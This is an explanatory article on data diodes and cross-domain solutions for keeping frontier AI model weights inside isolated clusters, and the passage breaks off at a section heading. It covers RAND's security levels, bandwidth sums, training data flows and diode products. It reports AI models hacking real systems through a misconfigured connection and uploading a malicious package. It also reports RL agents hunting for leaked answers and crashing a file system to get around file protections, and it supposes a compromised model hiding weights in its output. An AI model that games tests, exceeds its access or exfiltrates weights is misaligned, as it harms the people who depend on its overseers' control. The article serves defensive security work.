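# Data diodes and cross-domain solutions for isolated AI clusters

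## What data diodes, guards and isolated clusters are

A data diode is a network device that carries data in one direction only. A cross-domain solution is a larger system, often including diodes, that moves data between networks of different sensitivity and checks what it moves. Military and intelligence agencies use both to link classified networks to less sensitive ones, and nuclear power plants use diodes to shield their control systems. In recent years, security researchers have proposed similar isolation for AI clusters, the networked processors on which companies train and run their most capable models. The isolation is meant to protect the model's weights, which are stored as a very large file. A completely sealed cluster would be of little use, because code, datasets and users' questions have to get in, and experiment results and answers have to get out. Whether diodes and cross-domain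 solutions can carry that traffic without also letting the weights out depends largely on how fast the outbound links run and what inspects them.

### Terms

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model with its architecture and enough hardware, without collecting data, developing algorithms or paying for the training compute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US policy research organisation, focuses on weights because they hold the results of all that work and spending in one object. When the weights of a Meta language model leaked online in 2023, nobody could recall the copies.

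The size of model weights helps the defender, because moving terabytes of data takes a channel and time. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers the methods and know-how behind the models and notes that some of this knowledge can be passed on in a brief conversation. No network device can stop someone from sharing it that way.

A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy, separated from systems under another. A SECRET government network is one example. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) also counts the internet as a domain, one with no defined policy. When two domains are connected, the more sensitive is called the high side and the less sensitive the low side. In an AI company, the cluster that holds the weights would be the high side and the staff's office network the low side. Data travels inward when it moves towards the weights and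 outward when it moves away from them.

The simplest way to separate two domains is an air gap, meaning that they have no permanent connection. People carry files between them on drives or discs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that each transfer temporarily bridges the gap, usually without the filtering and logging that a purpose-built link can provide.

A data diode is a link that hardware restricts to one direction, usually a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intelligence agency might use one to copy public news onto a secret network. A firewall can also block outbound traffic, but *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) explains that it does not count as a diode because its rules are software, and an attacker who finds a vulnerability in the firewall can rewrite them.

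A guard inspects each item before it crosses between domains, then passes, alters or rejects it. On a military message link, for instance, a guard can read the classification field of every message and block those that the receiving network is not allowed to hold.

A cross-domain solution is the complete system around such parts. NIST's *cross domain solution* glossary entry defines it as a controlled interface through which people or machines access or transfer information between security domains. A typical example is a pair of diodes with filtering servers at each end, set up to carry business files in and out of a secret network. *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*, a primer from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, says such a system must prevent both data spills from the high side and attacks against it. The primer also separates transfer solutions, which move data, from access solutions,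 which let one person view several networks from a single machine. Transfer solutions matter most for a training cluster, since code and results have to move between domains.

*Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes cross-domain work as a way of analysing and controlling data flows through a whole system. It rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk.

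### Why direction decides what a diode protects

Story and den Besten compare two old results in computer security that explain what a one-way link can guarantee. The Bell–LaPadula model implies that a system that cannot send information out keeps its secrets even if an attacker controls it. The Biba model concerns integrity, meaning freedom from unauthorised change. Under this model, less trusted systems cannot corrupt a trusted system that cannot receive anything from them. A single diode provides only one of these guarantees.

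An inward diode on a cluster that holds weights lets engineers on the low side send in source code, software updates and training data. Even if an attacker hides malicious code in one of those datasets, and it runs and finds the weights, it cannot send them out because the cluster has no transmitter facing outward. The attacker can still do other harm, such as deleting files or tampering with the training run. The diode also blocks everything the engineers would like to get back, from error messages to finished results.

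An outward diode makes the opposite trade-off, letting data leave a network but not enter it. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) covers a common industrial use, in which a diode leads from an electricity system's control network to less secure networks outside. The operator wants readings to go out and no commands to come in, and the readings are not very secret. On an AI cluster, the same diode would shut out remote intruders just as well, but a threat already inside, such as a dishonest employee or malicious code that arrived with the hardware, could send the model weights out through it as easily as a log file.

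An AI developer needs traffic both ways, so it would naturally install two diodes pointing in opposite directions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes this as a common design for two-way transfer, with servers around the diodes that run separate filters for each direction. In its current security manual, the Directorate (2026) requires networks classified SECRET or TOP SECRET to have isolated upward and downward paths, each with its own security functions.

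Together, the two diodes form a two-way link, so neither guarantee holds. An attacker can send instructions in through one diode and receive data through the other. The Australian Signals Directorate lists among the basic threats to a cross-domain solution that malicious software may be sent up to the high side to make data leak back down the return path. Separate paths still help. The owner can make the outward path much slower than the inward one and inspect its traffic more closely, and an attacker who defeats the inward filter must still defeat the outward one.

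So the safety of the weights depends on the outward path, and above all on what inspects the data leaving through it. No filter can reliably catch all steganography, the hiding of data inside ordinary-looking data. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the methods of encoding as effectively unlimited. It concludes that a cross-domain solution that handles complex data types is unlikely to eliminate the risk of theft, and can only reduce the bandwidth of the hidden channels. The owner of the weights therefore has to assume that some data can leak and work out how many bits per second.

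A diode guarantees one-way flow only over its own fibre. Story and den Besten connected two computers through a home-made diode to test transfer software, but they also ran an ordinary two-way cable between the machines and added connections to a campus network to automate the experiments. Only software settings kept the test traffic on the diode. This is harmless in a test, but a similar cable on a cluster that holds model weights would make the diode pointless, because the weights could leave through the cable.

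### The reference model and the time to copy it

To compare one design with another it helps to fix a single example. The reference model here has about 2 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, which makes 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The size is an assumption, though a plausible one: RAND already put frontier models in the terabytes in 2024. The shortest time in which a link can carry the weights away is

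time = bits / rate

with the time in seconds and the rate in bits per second. At 100 gigabits per second the sum is 16 trillion divided by 100 billion, or 160 seconds.

| Outbound rate | Whole model (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (1 TB) | One tenth (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | 160 seconds | 80 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 1 Gbps | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 Mbps | 185 days | 93 days | 18.5 days |

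The same formula can be used to find the maximum transfer rate for a chosen copying time. To make a full copy take at least ten years, an owner must limit outbound traffic to an average of about 51 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem.

These figures are a best case for the thief, because they assume that the thief has the whole link and loses nothing to errors or legitimate traffic. The columns for smaller sizes matter because a thief may not need every bit. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, which halves the size of the reference model. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND considers it possible that a quarter of the weights would be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises defenders to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the size in memory, so a limit for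 a 2-terabyte model also has to be strict enough to protect 200 gigabytes.

### The security levels in RAND's 2024 report

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their answers to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should withstand. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND listed measures for each level as benchmarks, without claiming that the lists formed a complete standard.

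Limits on output first appear at SL3, as one of several ways to let researchers work with the weights. A server accepts any code and data they upload but limits what it returns, in RAND's example to 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying out the reference model at that rate would take about 570 years, but the limit applies only to that interface.

At SL4, hardware such as low-bandwidth cables must limit the data passing over every continuous connection between the protected setup and the outside world. RAND suggests a combined limit of perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year but says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed over whether such limits work at all. For the reference model, 5 percent is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second on average. At that rate, copying all the weights would take 20 years. If a tenth of the weights were enough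 for a thief, copying them would take two years, so a defender who follows RAND's advice on effective size would cut the limit to 10 gigabytes a year. All traffic must also pass through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code.

SL5 requires a completely isolated network wherever the weights are not in production use. RAND expected training and research that needs direct access to the weights to take place on this network, with people working locally and in person. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and it must be encrypted and carried on devices that hold at most a hundredth of the weights (20 gigabytes for the reference model). The total over all routes may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. That still allows 600 gigabytes a year, six times the SL4 example for a 2-terabyte model, and a full copy could leave in 40 months. So much of the protection has to come from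 the reviewers and from RAND's requirement that such transfers be rare.

Models that serve the public cannot run on a network like this, because their users reach them online. RAND proposed protecting these models with a new kind of hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which organisations keep their most valuable encryption keys. The new module would store the weights, perform inference (running the model to answer requests) and fine-tuning, and have no function that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no such device and called for further research and development before companies could serve production models at SL5. It judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024.

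The levels have stayed in use longer than the specific lists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the name and aim of SL5 from RAND and is intended as a standard for AI data centres based on them.

### A closed route and an absent one

From SL4 upward, RAND no longer trusts software assurances at the most critical points, and a series of tests in 2026 shows why. On July 30, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during exercises that measured their hacking ability. It found these incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, and a fourth, from January, came to light only in August. Every prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration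 in the test environments, all built by one outside partner. Claude Mythos 5 used the connection to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Nobody stole weights, and the models were carrying out assigned hacking exercises, so the incidents don't measure how often an AI cluster would leak. They do show how isolation by configuration fails. The route exists, and the setting that is supposed to keep it closed can be wrong for months before anyone looks. A diode has no setting that opens the return path. Someone could still lay a second cable next to it, but they would have to be in the building, and an inspector could find the cable.

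## What a frontier training programme sends in and out

An outbound limit can be only as tight as the developer's own work allows. Training a frontier model moves more than an exabyte (a million terabytes) of data, but nearly all of it travels between machines that hold the weights. Much less needs to cross the boundary, and most of that goes inward.

### A documented model as the starting point

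The leading closed labs publish little about their training, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers put the weights online. However, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six fully open models, notes that developers of open-weight models rarely release the data and intermediate states behind them. The largest of the six has 375 billion parameters, far fewer than the reference model's 2 trillion.

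DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a closer match. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model in *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the reference model falls between the two in size. DeepSeek describes its methods in detail but gives no network measurements. Several volumes below are therefore calculated from its figures, using assumptions that could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

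A model learns in steps, each of which processes a batch of text and slightly adjusts the model's weights. DeepSeek's batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, so training on 33 trillion tokens takes at least 350,000 steps. DeepSeek doesn't say how long a step lasted. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a study of traffic inside AI clusters, gives ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude. At that pace, the run would last at least 40 days.

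### Datasets

Training data is the largest flow that has to come in. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Software commonly stores a token as a 4-byte number, so the same number of text tokens would take up 60 terabytes. A link of 1 gigabit per second would carry that in 5.6 days.

Pictures take far more space than text. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later model that reads both text and images, DeepSeek first trained the image-reading component on about 47 billion pictures with captions. It shrank the larger ones to at most 224 by 224 pixels. If a picture of that size takes 20 kilobytes, the collection comes to 0.94 petabytes. At 100 kilobytes each, closer to the size of an ordinary web image, it would come to 4.7 petabytes.

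| Dataset | Size | 1 Gbps | 10 Gbps | 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion text tokens | 60 TB | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 80 minutes |
| 33 trillion text tokens | 132 TB | 12 days | 29 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Multimodal, small pictures | 1 PB | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| Multimodal, larger pictures | 4.7 PB | 435 days | 44 days | 4.4 days |

It is therefore better to clean and shrink the data on the low side. The web crawler has to run there anyway, because it can't fetch a page without sending a request. For documents that mix text and pictures, DeepSeek already filters the text first and downloads pictures only for the documents that pass.

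The whole dataset doesn't have to arrive before training starts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives a condition under which loading data never holds up the GPUs, the processors that do the computing:

ρ / B_IO < C / B_GPU

Here ρ is the number of raw bytes per token, B_IO the rate at which storage delivers bytes, C the computation each token needs, and B_GPU the rate at which the GPUs compute. The left side is the time to fetch a token and the right side the time to process it. DeepSeek applies the condition to its file system, but it also holds for a one-way link. At 4 bytes per token, GPUs that process 94.4 million tokens every ten seconds consume 38 megabytes per second, so a steady 0.3 gigabits per second keeps up with a text dataset. A petabyte spread over the same 40 days needs about 2.3 gigabits per second. A faster link would save a team from waiting when it decides to use different data,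 but the training run doesn't require one.

### Code and packages

A change to the developer's own source code is usually a few kilobytes. Outside software is bulkier, and engineers often don't know in advance which version they need. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), whose largest model was trained on 2,048 GPUs, describes a binary search through nightly versions of a package to find one that worked well. Each try halves the number of versions left to search, so 64 versions take six tries. If each version had to wait a day for inspection, the search would take most of a week.

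Copying all 64 versions inward at once would be quicker. If each is 3 gigabytes, the full 192 gigabytes would take about 26 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Bulk copying would also remove a small outward flow, the requests that machines send when they download packages on demand. An attacker could encode data in the choice and timing of those requests. However, the developer would have to scan a large amount of software that nobody will use.

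### Checkpoints and weight updates

A checkpoint is a saved state from which training can resume after a failure. It is several times larger than the finished weights because training needs more precision. DeepSeek keeps a master copy of the weights at 4 bytes per parameter, and its main optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) also keeps a running average for each parameter. If that average also takes 4 bytes, a checkpoint of the reference model is 16 terabytes. Saving one every hour would continuously fill a 36-gigabit-per-second link.

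Restarts are a normal part of training. DeepSeek's runs had sudden jumps in the error measure, and DeepSeek made its software detect a jump and return to an earlier state automatically. The Arcee team had recurring GPU faults and relied on fast network storage to restart quickly. Checkpoints therefore have to be stored close to the GPUs, and since each contains the complete weights, the storage system also belongs inside the boundary.

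The later stages of training put still more weights into storage. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them. It kept the specialists' weights in central storage and loaded them as needed. A boundary around only the GPUs would leave those stored weights outside.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, adds another internal flow. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system in which a trainer repeatedly sends updated weights to the inference servers that generate the next attempts. For the reference model, each update would be 2 terabytes, or 1 terabyte in a four-bit format like the one DeepSeek uses for most of its weights at this stage. The inference servers also have to be on the high side.

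### Gradients and the July 2026 interconnect study

Large training runs use many copies of the model, each working on part of the batch. Each copy calculates gradients, which indicate how each weight should change, and the copies combine them before the next step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model with 671 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per gradient, a full set is 1.34 terabytes. If each copy sends and receives that much every ten seconds, it needs more than 260 gigabytes per second. By the same calculation, the reference model produces 4 terabytes of gradients per step, or about 1.4 exabytes over 350,000 steps.

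Inference needs much less bandwidth than training because the copies of the model don't have to exchange anything with one another. A group of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at 2 bytes per token, handles about 1.4 megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their estimates imprecise, but the training and inference rates differ by a factor of nearly 200,000.

They then measured the difference on real hardware, aiming to help a company prove to an outside party that its chips serve users and do not train new models. They rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and joined them with a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. For training, they fine-tuned two small language models, one with 8 billion parameters. For inference, they generated text, pictures and short videos.

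Training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Once the model had loaded, inference stayed below the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with text averaging about 10 kilobytes per second and pictures peaking at around 700. Loading the model briefly exceeded the limit, so an operator would need an exception for it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to get around their limit with DiLoCo, a training method that cuts communication. Each of the two servers trained alone for 500 steps before they combined their changes. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still showed up as bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above anything inference produced.

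The experiment used only four GPUs, while production systems spread a model over dozens. It also didn't cover reinforcement learning, which combines a lot of inference with a little conventional training. The monitor was software on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could have falsified its readings. The gap between training and inference is wide enough that these weaknesses probably don't reverse it, but the exact thresholds may not apply to a frontier cluster.

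A bandwidth limit low enough to stop training is still far too high to protect weights. At 1 megabyte per second, a full copy of the reference model could be sent out in 23 days. Even the text workload's average of 10 kilobytes (80 kilobits) per second exceeds the 51 kilobits per second at which a full copy would take ten years. Low-communication training doesn't make gradients safe to send across the boundary either. For the reference model, every exchange would still contain a value for each of 2 trillion parameters, and anyone who had the starting weights and the update rule could use the combined changes to calculate the new weights.

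### Sandboxes for reinforcement learning

A coding model learns by working in sandboxes, isolated environments where it can edit files and run programs. It sends a command and uses the output to choose its next step. When it finishes, automatic tests score the result. Companies run sandboxes in very large numbers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which a single unit of about 160 servers runs 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 open at once.

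DeepSeek already isolates its GPU servers, which it treats as trusted, from its sandboxes, which run code that the model wrote and may reach outside networks. The two sides can communicate only through one gateway. A developer might be tempted to make this the boundary of the high side and leave the sandboxes outside it.

That would turn every command from the model into outward traffic. If each session includes 40 kilobytes of commands and edited files, 3 million sessions a day would send out 120 gigabytes. At that rate, a compromised model could send out the entire reference model in 17 days, hidden in the text it writes. The commands also need fast answers. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an empty command took a median of 2 milliseconds on Amazon's sandbox service, compared with 14 and 204 milliseconds on two open-source systems. Sandboxes in the paper's sample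 spent 74 to 91 percent of their time waiting for the model, so an extra second per command might be bearable, but human approval of each command would not.

Putting the sandboxes inside the cluster and cutting them off from the internet is safer. Amazon's service already blocks outbound connections from its coding sandboxes. This seems to affect few test results. When Yan and colleagues denied outbound traffic, the tests gave a different verdict on 11 of 500 known solutions. *LEGO-RL* reduces the need for internet access by packing the software that the tests need into the sandbox in advance. For tasks that involve business software, DeepSeek builds tools that imitate the real ones. Web search is harder to bring inside. *K2-Horizon* includes reinforcement learning for search, which a sealed cluster could support only by holding a large local copy of the web or letting queries out.

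When the sandboxes run inside the boundary, the main flow across it is sandbox images, the files that contain the operating system, code and tools for each task. Huang and colleagues count more than 130 terabytes of images in use during one week. Even if every image were new that week, transferring them would require an average of only 1.8 gigabits per second. The actual rate is probably lower, since DeepSeek stores the operating system, task files and tools as separate layers and can replace one without the others.

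The sandboxes still need a barrier between them and the weights. In DeepSeek's training runs, agents searched log files for leftover answers and scanned for software mirrors that might contain finished solutions. One agent brought down a file system while trying to get around the file protections. DeepSeek's gateway would therefore remain useful as an inner boundary, but the outer one should be physical where possible. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access, and all six could reach the internet because the software that created them had never installed the block.

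### Logs, test results and interpretability data

Engineers outside the boundary want to know whether a training run is going well. If the training software reports 1,000 numbers per step at 4 bytes each, the data averages 3.2 kilobits per second and totals 1.4 gigabytes over the run. A few minutes' delay does no harm, because the software that reacts to sudden failures runs inside the boundary.

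Readings from the hardware are larger. Fifty 8-byte readings from each of 2,048 GPUs every 15 seconds make 437 kilobits per second, more than eight times the ten-year rate. DeepSeek also logs every token that its models generate during reinforcement learning, so that it can resume interrupted work. A thousand GPUs, each generating 10,000 tokens per second, would write 3.5 terabytes a day at 4 bytes per token. Logs can also grow by accident. One of DeepSeek's agents ran a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform recorded tens of gigabytes of it. Detailed logs should therefore stay inside, where programs can condense them into short reports.

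Evaluation results vary even more in size. To rate DeepSeek-V4's programming ability, DeepSeek had the model write 32 solutions to each of 114 contest problems. In the most thorough mode, each attempt could run to 384,000 tokens, so the full text could reach 5.6 gigabytes. The result is a single rating of about four digits. A researcher who wants to understand a failure needs to read some of the text, but can usually do that inside or ask for a few examples. Sending out all 5.6 gigabytes would use more than a twentieth of the 100 gigabytes a year in RAND's SL4 example.

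Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, need the most data per word of text. They examine activations, the intermediate values that the model calculates as it reads. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and the basic vector in each contains 7,168 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one vector from every layer takes up about 875 kilobytes per token. A million tokens, roughly the length of several novels, would produce 875 gigabytes. The analysis has to run next to the model, and researchers can export the results as a chart or a written finding.

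### User requests and answers

Unlike a training cluster, a service has customers, and its answers have to reach them within seconds. An attacker who could use all of the 1.4 megabytes per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin give for 72 GPUs could carry away the reference model in 16 days. A large provider has many such groups of GPUs, and any cap on outbound data has to be high enough to let through all the text it sends each day. The developer can keep this traffic out of the training cluster by serving users from a separate facility, but that facility then needs its own copy of the weights and a boundary to protect them.

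### When agents run the experiments

AI agents can start far more experiments than people can, but the traffic doesn't grow in proportion. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, about 26,000 per run. Each run used only 24 to 88 different sandbox images. At 6 gigabytes each, the size of DeepSeek's images for Python tasks, 88 images come to about 530 gigabytes. The developer sends the images in once, so starting ten times as many sandboxes from them adds no image traffic.

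Research experiments follow the same pattern. Suppose each experiment needs a 20-kilobyte code change and returns 5 kilobytes of results. Ten thousand experiments a day would bring in 200 megabytes and send out 50 megabytes, an average outward rate of 4.6 kilobits per second. The traffic in both directions would take more than 600 years to add up to one 60-terabyte dataset.

The number of items is a bigger problem. If a reviewer takes five minutes to approve each result, 100 experiments a day would keep one person busy, and 10,000 would occupy more than 100 people. The developer could replace most of the reviewers with automatic checks, but the safety of the weights would then depend on how well those checks work. Alternatively, the agents could run on the high side, as the SL5 standard describes for some research, compare the results there and send out a single summary.

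### The flows to test against

In this table, "internal" means that the data moves only between machines on the high side. Volumes that depend on model size are for the reference model, except the activations figure, which uses the dimensions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The delays are estimates of what a team could accept without losing much speed.

| Flow | Direction | Volume | Frequency | Tolerable delay | Needs to cross? |
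|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Inward | Kilobytes per change | Many times a day | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Software packages | Inward | 192 GB for 64 versions | Daily or weekly | Hours to a day | Yes, in bulk |
| Text datasets | Inward | 60–132 TB | Once per large run | Days | Yes |
| Multimodal datasets | Inward | 1–4.7 PB | Once per large run | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Sandbox images | Inward | Up to 130 TB a week | Weekly | Hours to days | Yes |
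| Checkpoints | Internal | 16 TB each | Hourly | Minutes | No |
| Gradients | Internal | 4 TB per model copy | Every 10 seconds | Under a second | No |
| Weight updates to inference servers | Internal | 1–2 TB each | After each training round | Seconds to minutes | No |
| Sandbox commands and replies | Internal | 120 GB of commands a day | Continuous | About a second | No, if the sandboxes are inside |
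| Training metrics | Outward | 3.2 kbps | Every step | Minutes | Yes |
| Hardware readings | Internal | 437 kbps | Every 15 seconds | Seconds | Summaries only |
| Token logs | Internal | 3.5 TB a day per 1,000 GPUs | Continuous | Under a second | No |
| Evaluation results | Outward | Kilobytes for scores, up to 5.6 GB with full text | Per evaluation | Hours | Scores and a few examples |
| Activations for interpretability | Internal | 875 GB per million tokens | Per study | Hours | Findings only |
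| Agents' experiments | Both | 200 MB in and 50 MB out a day | 10,000 a day | Minutes | Summaries only, if the agents are inside |
| User requests and answers | Both | 1.4 MB per second per 72 GPUs | Continuous | Seconds | Yes, at the serving facility |

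## The 100-gigabit data diode

Datasets, software and sandbox images are the largest flows that have to cross the boundary, and all of them go inward, so a developer could send them through a diode. Several companies now advertise diodes that run at 100 gigabits per second, fast enough to bring in a 60-terabyte text dataset in 80 minutes. However, the receiving end of a diode can't tell the sender that data is missing, which makes it hard to deliver large files intact at full speed. The makers of these diodes also don't list the top security ratings that some slower diodes have.

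### Products and ratings

The most complete of the fast products is the Talon Torrent from the US company Owl Cyber Defense. The company's brochure, *Next-Gen High Speed Data Diode Solutions* (2025), describes a sending card and a receiving card in two separate servers, connected by fibre. The system transfers files at up to 100 gigabits per second, and slower versions run at 50 and 10. Each card contains an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the maker can program for a particular task. The FPGA takes incoming network traffic apart and converts it for the one-way link, which many other diodes do in software. The company's product page, *Owl Talon Torrent*, offers complete rack systems and says that card kits for customers' own servers will follow.

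Patton's *FiberPlex QSFX-100DD 100 Gigabit QSFP Data Diode Module for Uni-Directional Cyber Security* is a pair of plug-in modules that fit standard 100-gigabit sockets. One module can only transmit and the other can only receive. They provide only the optical part, and a customer would need separate software to send files through them. Patton lists both modules for pre-order. Garland Technology's *1U Hardware Data Diode* is a box with four independent one-way pairs of 100-gigabit ports. It needs no configuration and is meant mainly to feed network traffic to monitoring equipment.

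All these speeds are the manufacturers' figures, and nobody appears to have published independent measurements of a 100-gigabit model. Story and den Besten, who tested a home-made diode at 1 gigabit per second, note that vendors publish no data on the reliability of their diodes.

Slower diodes have gone through much stricter checks. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, rates how thoroughly an evaluator has examined the maker's claims, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. In February 2026 Germany's federal office for information security renewed its certificate for a 10-gigabit diode from the Danish company Arbit. The diode is rated EAL 7 with an extra requirement for fixing flaws, which vendors shorten to EAL 7+ (BSI, 2026). NCC Group's *Sophisticated protection against sophisticated attacks* (2023) describes the Fox DataDiode, which has the same rating and comes in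 1- and 10-gigabit versions. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* lists another diode at this level but gives no speed. Thales' *Elips Secure Diode* is faster, at up to 25 gigabits per second, and has French approval for data classified up to Très Secret.

| Product | Maker | Speed | What enforces the direction | Rating or approval listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talon Torrent | Owl Cyber Defense | Up to 100 Gbps | Separate sending and receiving cards | US government use |
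| QSFX-100DD | Patton | 100 Gbps | Modules that only transmit or only receive | None |
| 1U Hardware Data Diode | Garland Technology | Four links of 100 Gbps | One-way connections between ports | None |
| Elips SD | Thales | Up to 25 Gbps | Passive optical part | French Très Secret |
| Data Diode 10 GbE | BSI certificate for Arbit | 10 Gbps | Photodiode module | EAL 7+ |
| Fox DataDiode | NCC Group | 1 or 10 Gbps | Single strand of fibre | EAL 7+ |

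The Arbit certificate covers only a small plug-in module and its installation guide, which is less than a buyer might assume. The module turns light into an electrical signal and has no logic or settings, so the evaluators had little to examine. A plain optical module like Patton's would probably be easier to bring to EAL 7 than an FPGA that processes network protocols, because the FPGA gives evaluators far more to verify.

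A module's certificate does not cover the servers on either side. Arbit (2024) lists email, shared folders and web interfaces among the traffic its system can handle, all of which depends on those servers. The certificate also assumes that a trained installer fits the module and that nobody else can get to it, which matters because a technician can change a plug-in module in seconds. Other countries in the international recognition agreement accept the certificate only up to EAL 2, so an American developer would have to do much of the checking again.

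A developer may not need a 100-gigabit diode. Sending a petabyte of training data over a 40-day run takes about 2.3 gigabits per second, and the largest estimate for sandbox images adds 1.8. One certified 10-gigabit diode could carry both. With larger pictures, the dataset grows to 4.7 petabytes and the total to about 12.7 gigabits per second, which would take two such diodes in parallel. A 100-gigabit diode would mainly shorten the wait when a team needs a whole new dataset at once.

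The direction of a fast link matters more than its rated speed. Owl Cyber Defense's brochure lists AI training among the Talon Torrent's uses, with data moving from classified to unclassified systems. On a cluster that holds model weights, a diode pointing that way would provide a fast route for taking them out.

### How the light travels one way

An ordinary fibre connection has a transmitter and a receiver at each end, while a diode has only a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. In Patton's design, the sending module contains four lasers, each transmitting 25 gigabits per second at its own wavelength. The four beams share a single fibre up to 10 kilometres long. At the far end, the receiving module separates the wavelengths, and light sensors turn each beam back into an electrical signal. The network equipment then reassembles the four streams into packets.

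The receiving module has no laser, so nothing at that end can send light back. Each module also has only one opening for a fibre. The certification report on Arbit's diode states that the correctly installed module cannot emit light that contains any information from its output side.

Story and den Besten built the same thing more cheaply, with about $70 worth of parts, mainly two ordinary converters between copper cable and fibre. They connected the sending converter to the receiving one and covered the receiver's transmit port with electrical tape. This was enough for their experiments, but the transmitter is still there behind the tape, and on an inward link it would be on the high side.

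Standard network equipment doesn't work over a one-way link on its own, because during setup each converter waits for a signal from the other before sending data. Story and den Besten solved this with a splitter that sends part of the transmitter's light to the receiving converter and the rest back into the sending converter's receive port. The sending converter detects its own signal and brings the link up. The loop carries no information from the high side, since all the light comes from the sender.

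A 100-gigabit Ethernet port has a similar safeguard. If it receives no usable signal, it normally stops sending data and transmits a fault message instead. A diode maker can get around this by looping the sender's signal back, supplying a substitute signal, or using a network card that ignores the fault. Patton's transmitting module has no second opening for a fibre loop, so either the module has to create the signal internally or the network card has to work without one. None of the three 100-gigabit product descriptions specifies the method, so a buyer would need to check that the diode works with the intended network cards.

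The sending computer also can't look up the receiver's hardware address in the normal way, by sending a request over the network, because the reply can't come back through the diode. Story and den Besten entered the address by hand. Their own programs could instead avoid the lookup by addressing packets to every machine on the link.

### What the missing replies would have done

Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which the receiver constantly sends acknowledgements back to the sender. The sender uses them to identify and resend missing data. They also include how much more data the receiver can accept, which keeps the sender from overwhelming it. A diode blocks these acknowledgements, so the sender has to use a protocol such as UDP, which transmits each packet once and requires no reply.

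The loss of retransmission matters even on a very good network. *A 40 Gbit/s FPGA-based RoCEv2 transport for detector readout* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moves data from a particle detector in Beijing to a server. The team ran three transfers of 16.4 terabytes, each eight times the size of the reference model. The network dropped four packets in one transfer and five in each of the others, out of about 16 billion per transfer. All three transfers finished intact because the receiver detected every gap and requested the missing data.

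Those gaps would have remained across a diode. The three runs lost an average of one packet per 3.5 terabytes. If losses occur independently at that rate, a 2-terabyte file has about a 43 percent chance of losing at least one packet.

Dong and colleagues showed the value of flow control in a separate test. They wrote 40 gigabytes to a solid-state drive at almost 40 gigabits per second, and the drive fell behind. The receiver signalled 693 times that it wasn't ready. The sender slowed to about 36 gigabits per second and resent 7,508 packets, and the transfer finished correctly. A sender behind a diode would have continued at full speed, and the receiver would have had to discard whatever it couldn't store.

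Errors on the fibre also cause losses. Designers of Ethernet optics commonly aim for no more than one wrong bit in a trillion, an error rate of 10⁻¹². The expected number of errors is

wrong bits = bits sent × error rate

A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so an error rate of 10⁻¹² per bit would produce about 16 wrong bits. The receiving network card discards any packet that fails its checksum, so one wrong bit usually results in the loss of a whole packet. At 8 kilobytes per packet, the file would be missing about 16 of its 244 million packets.

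How much this matters depends on the file. A few damaged sentences in a dataset would hardly affect training, but a single gap can make a compressed archive unreadable or stop a program from running.

### Receiving 12.5 gigabytes every second

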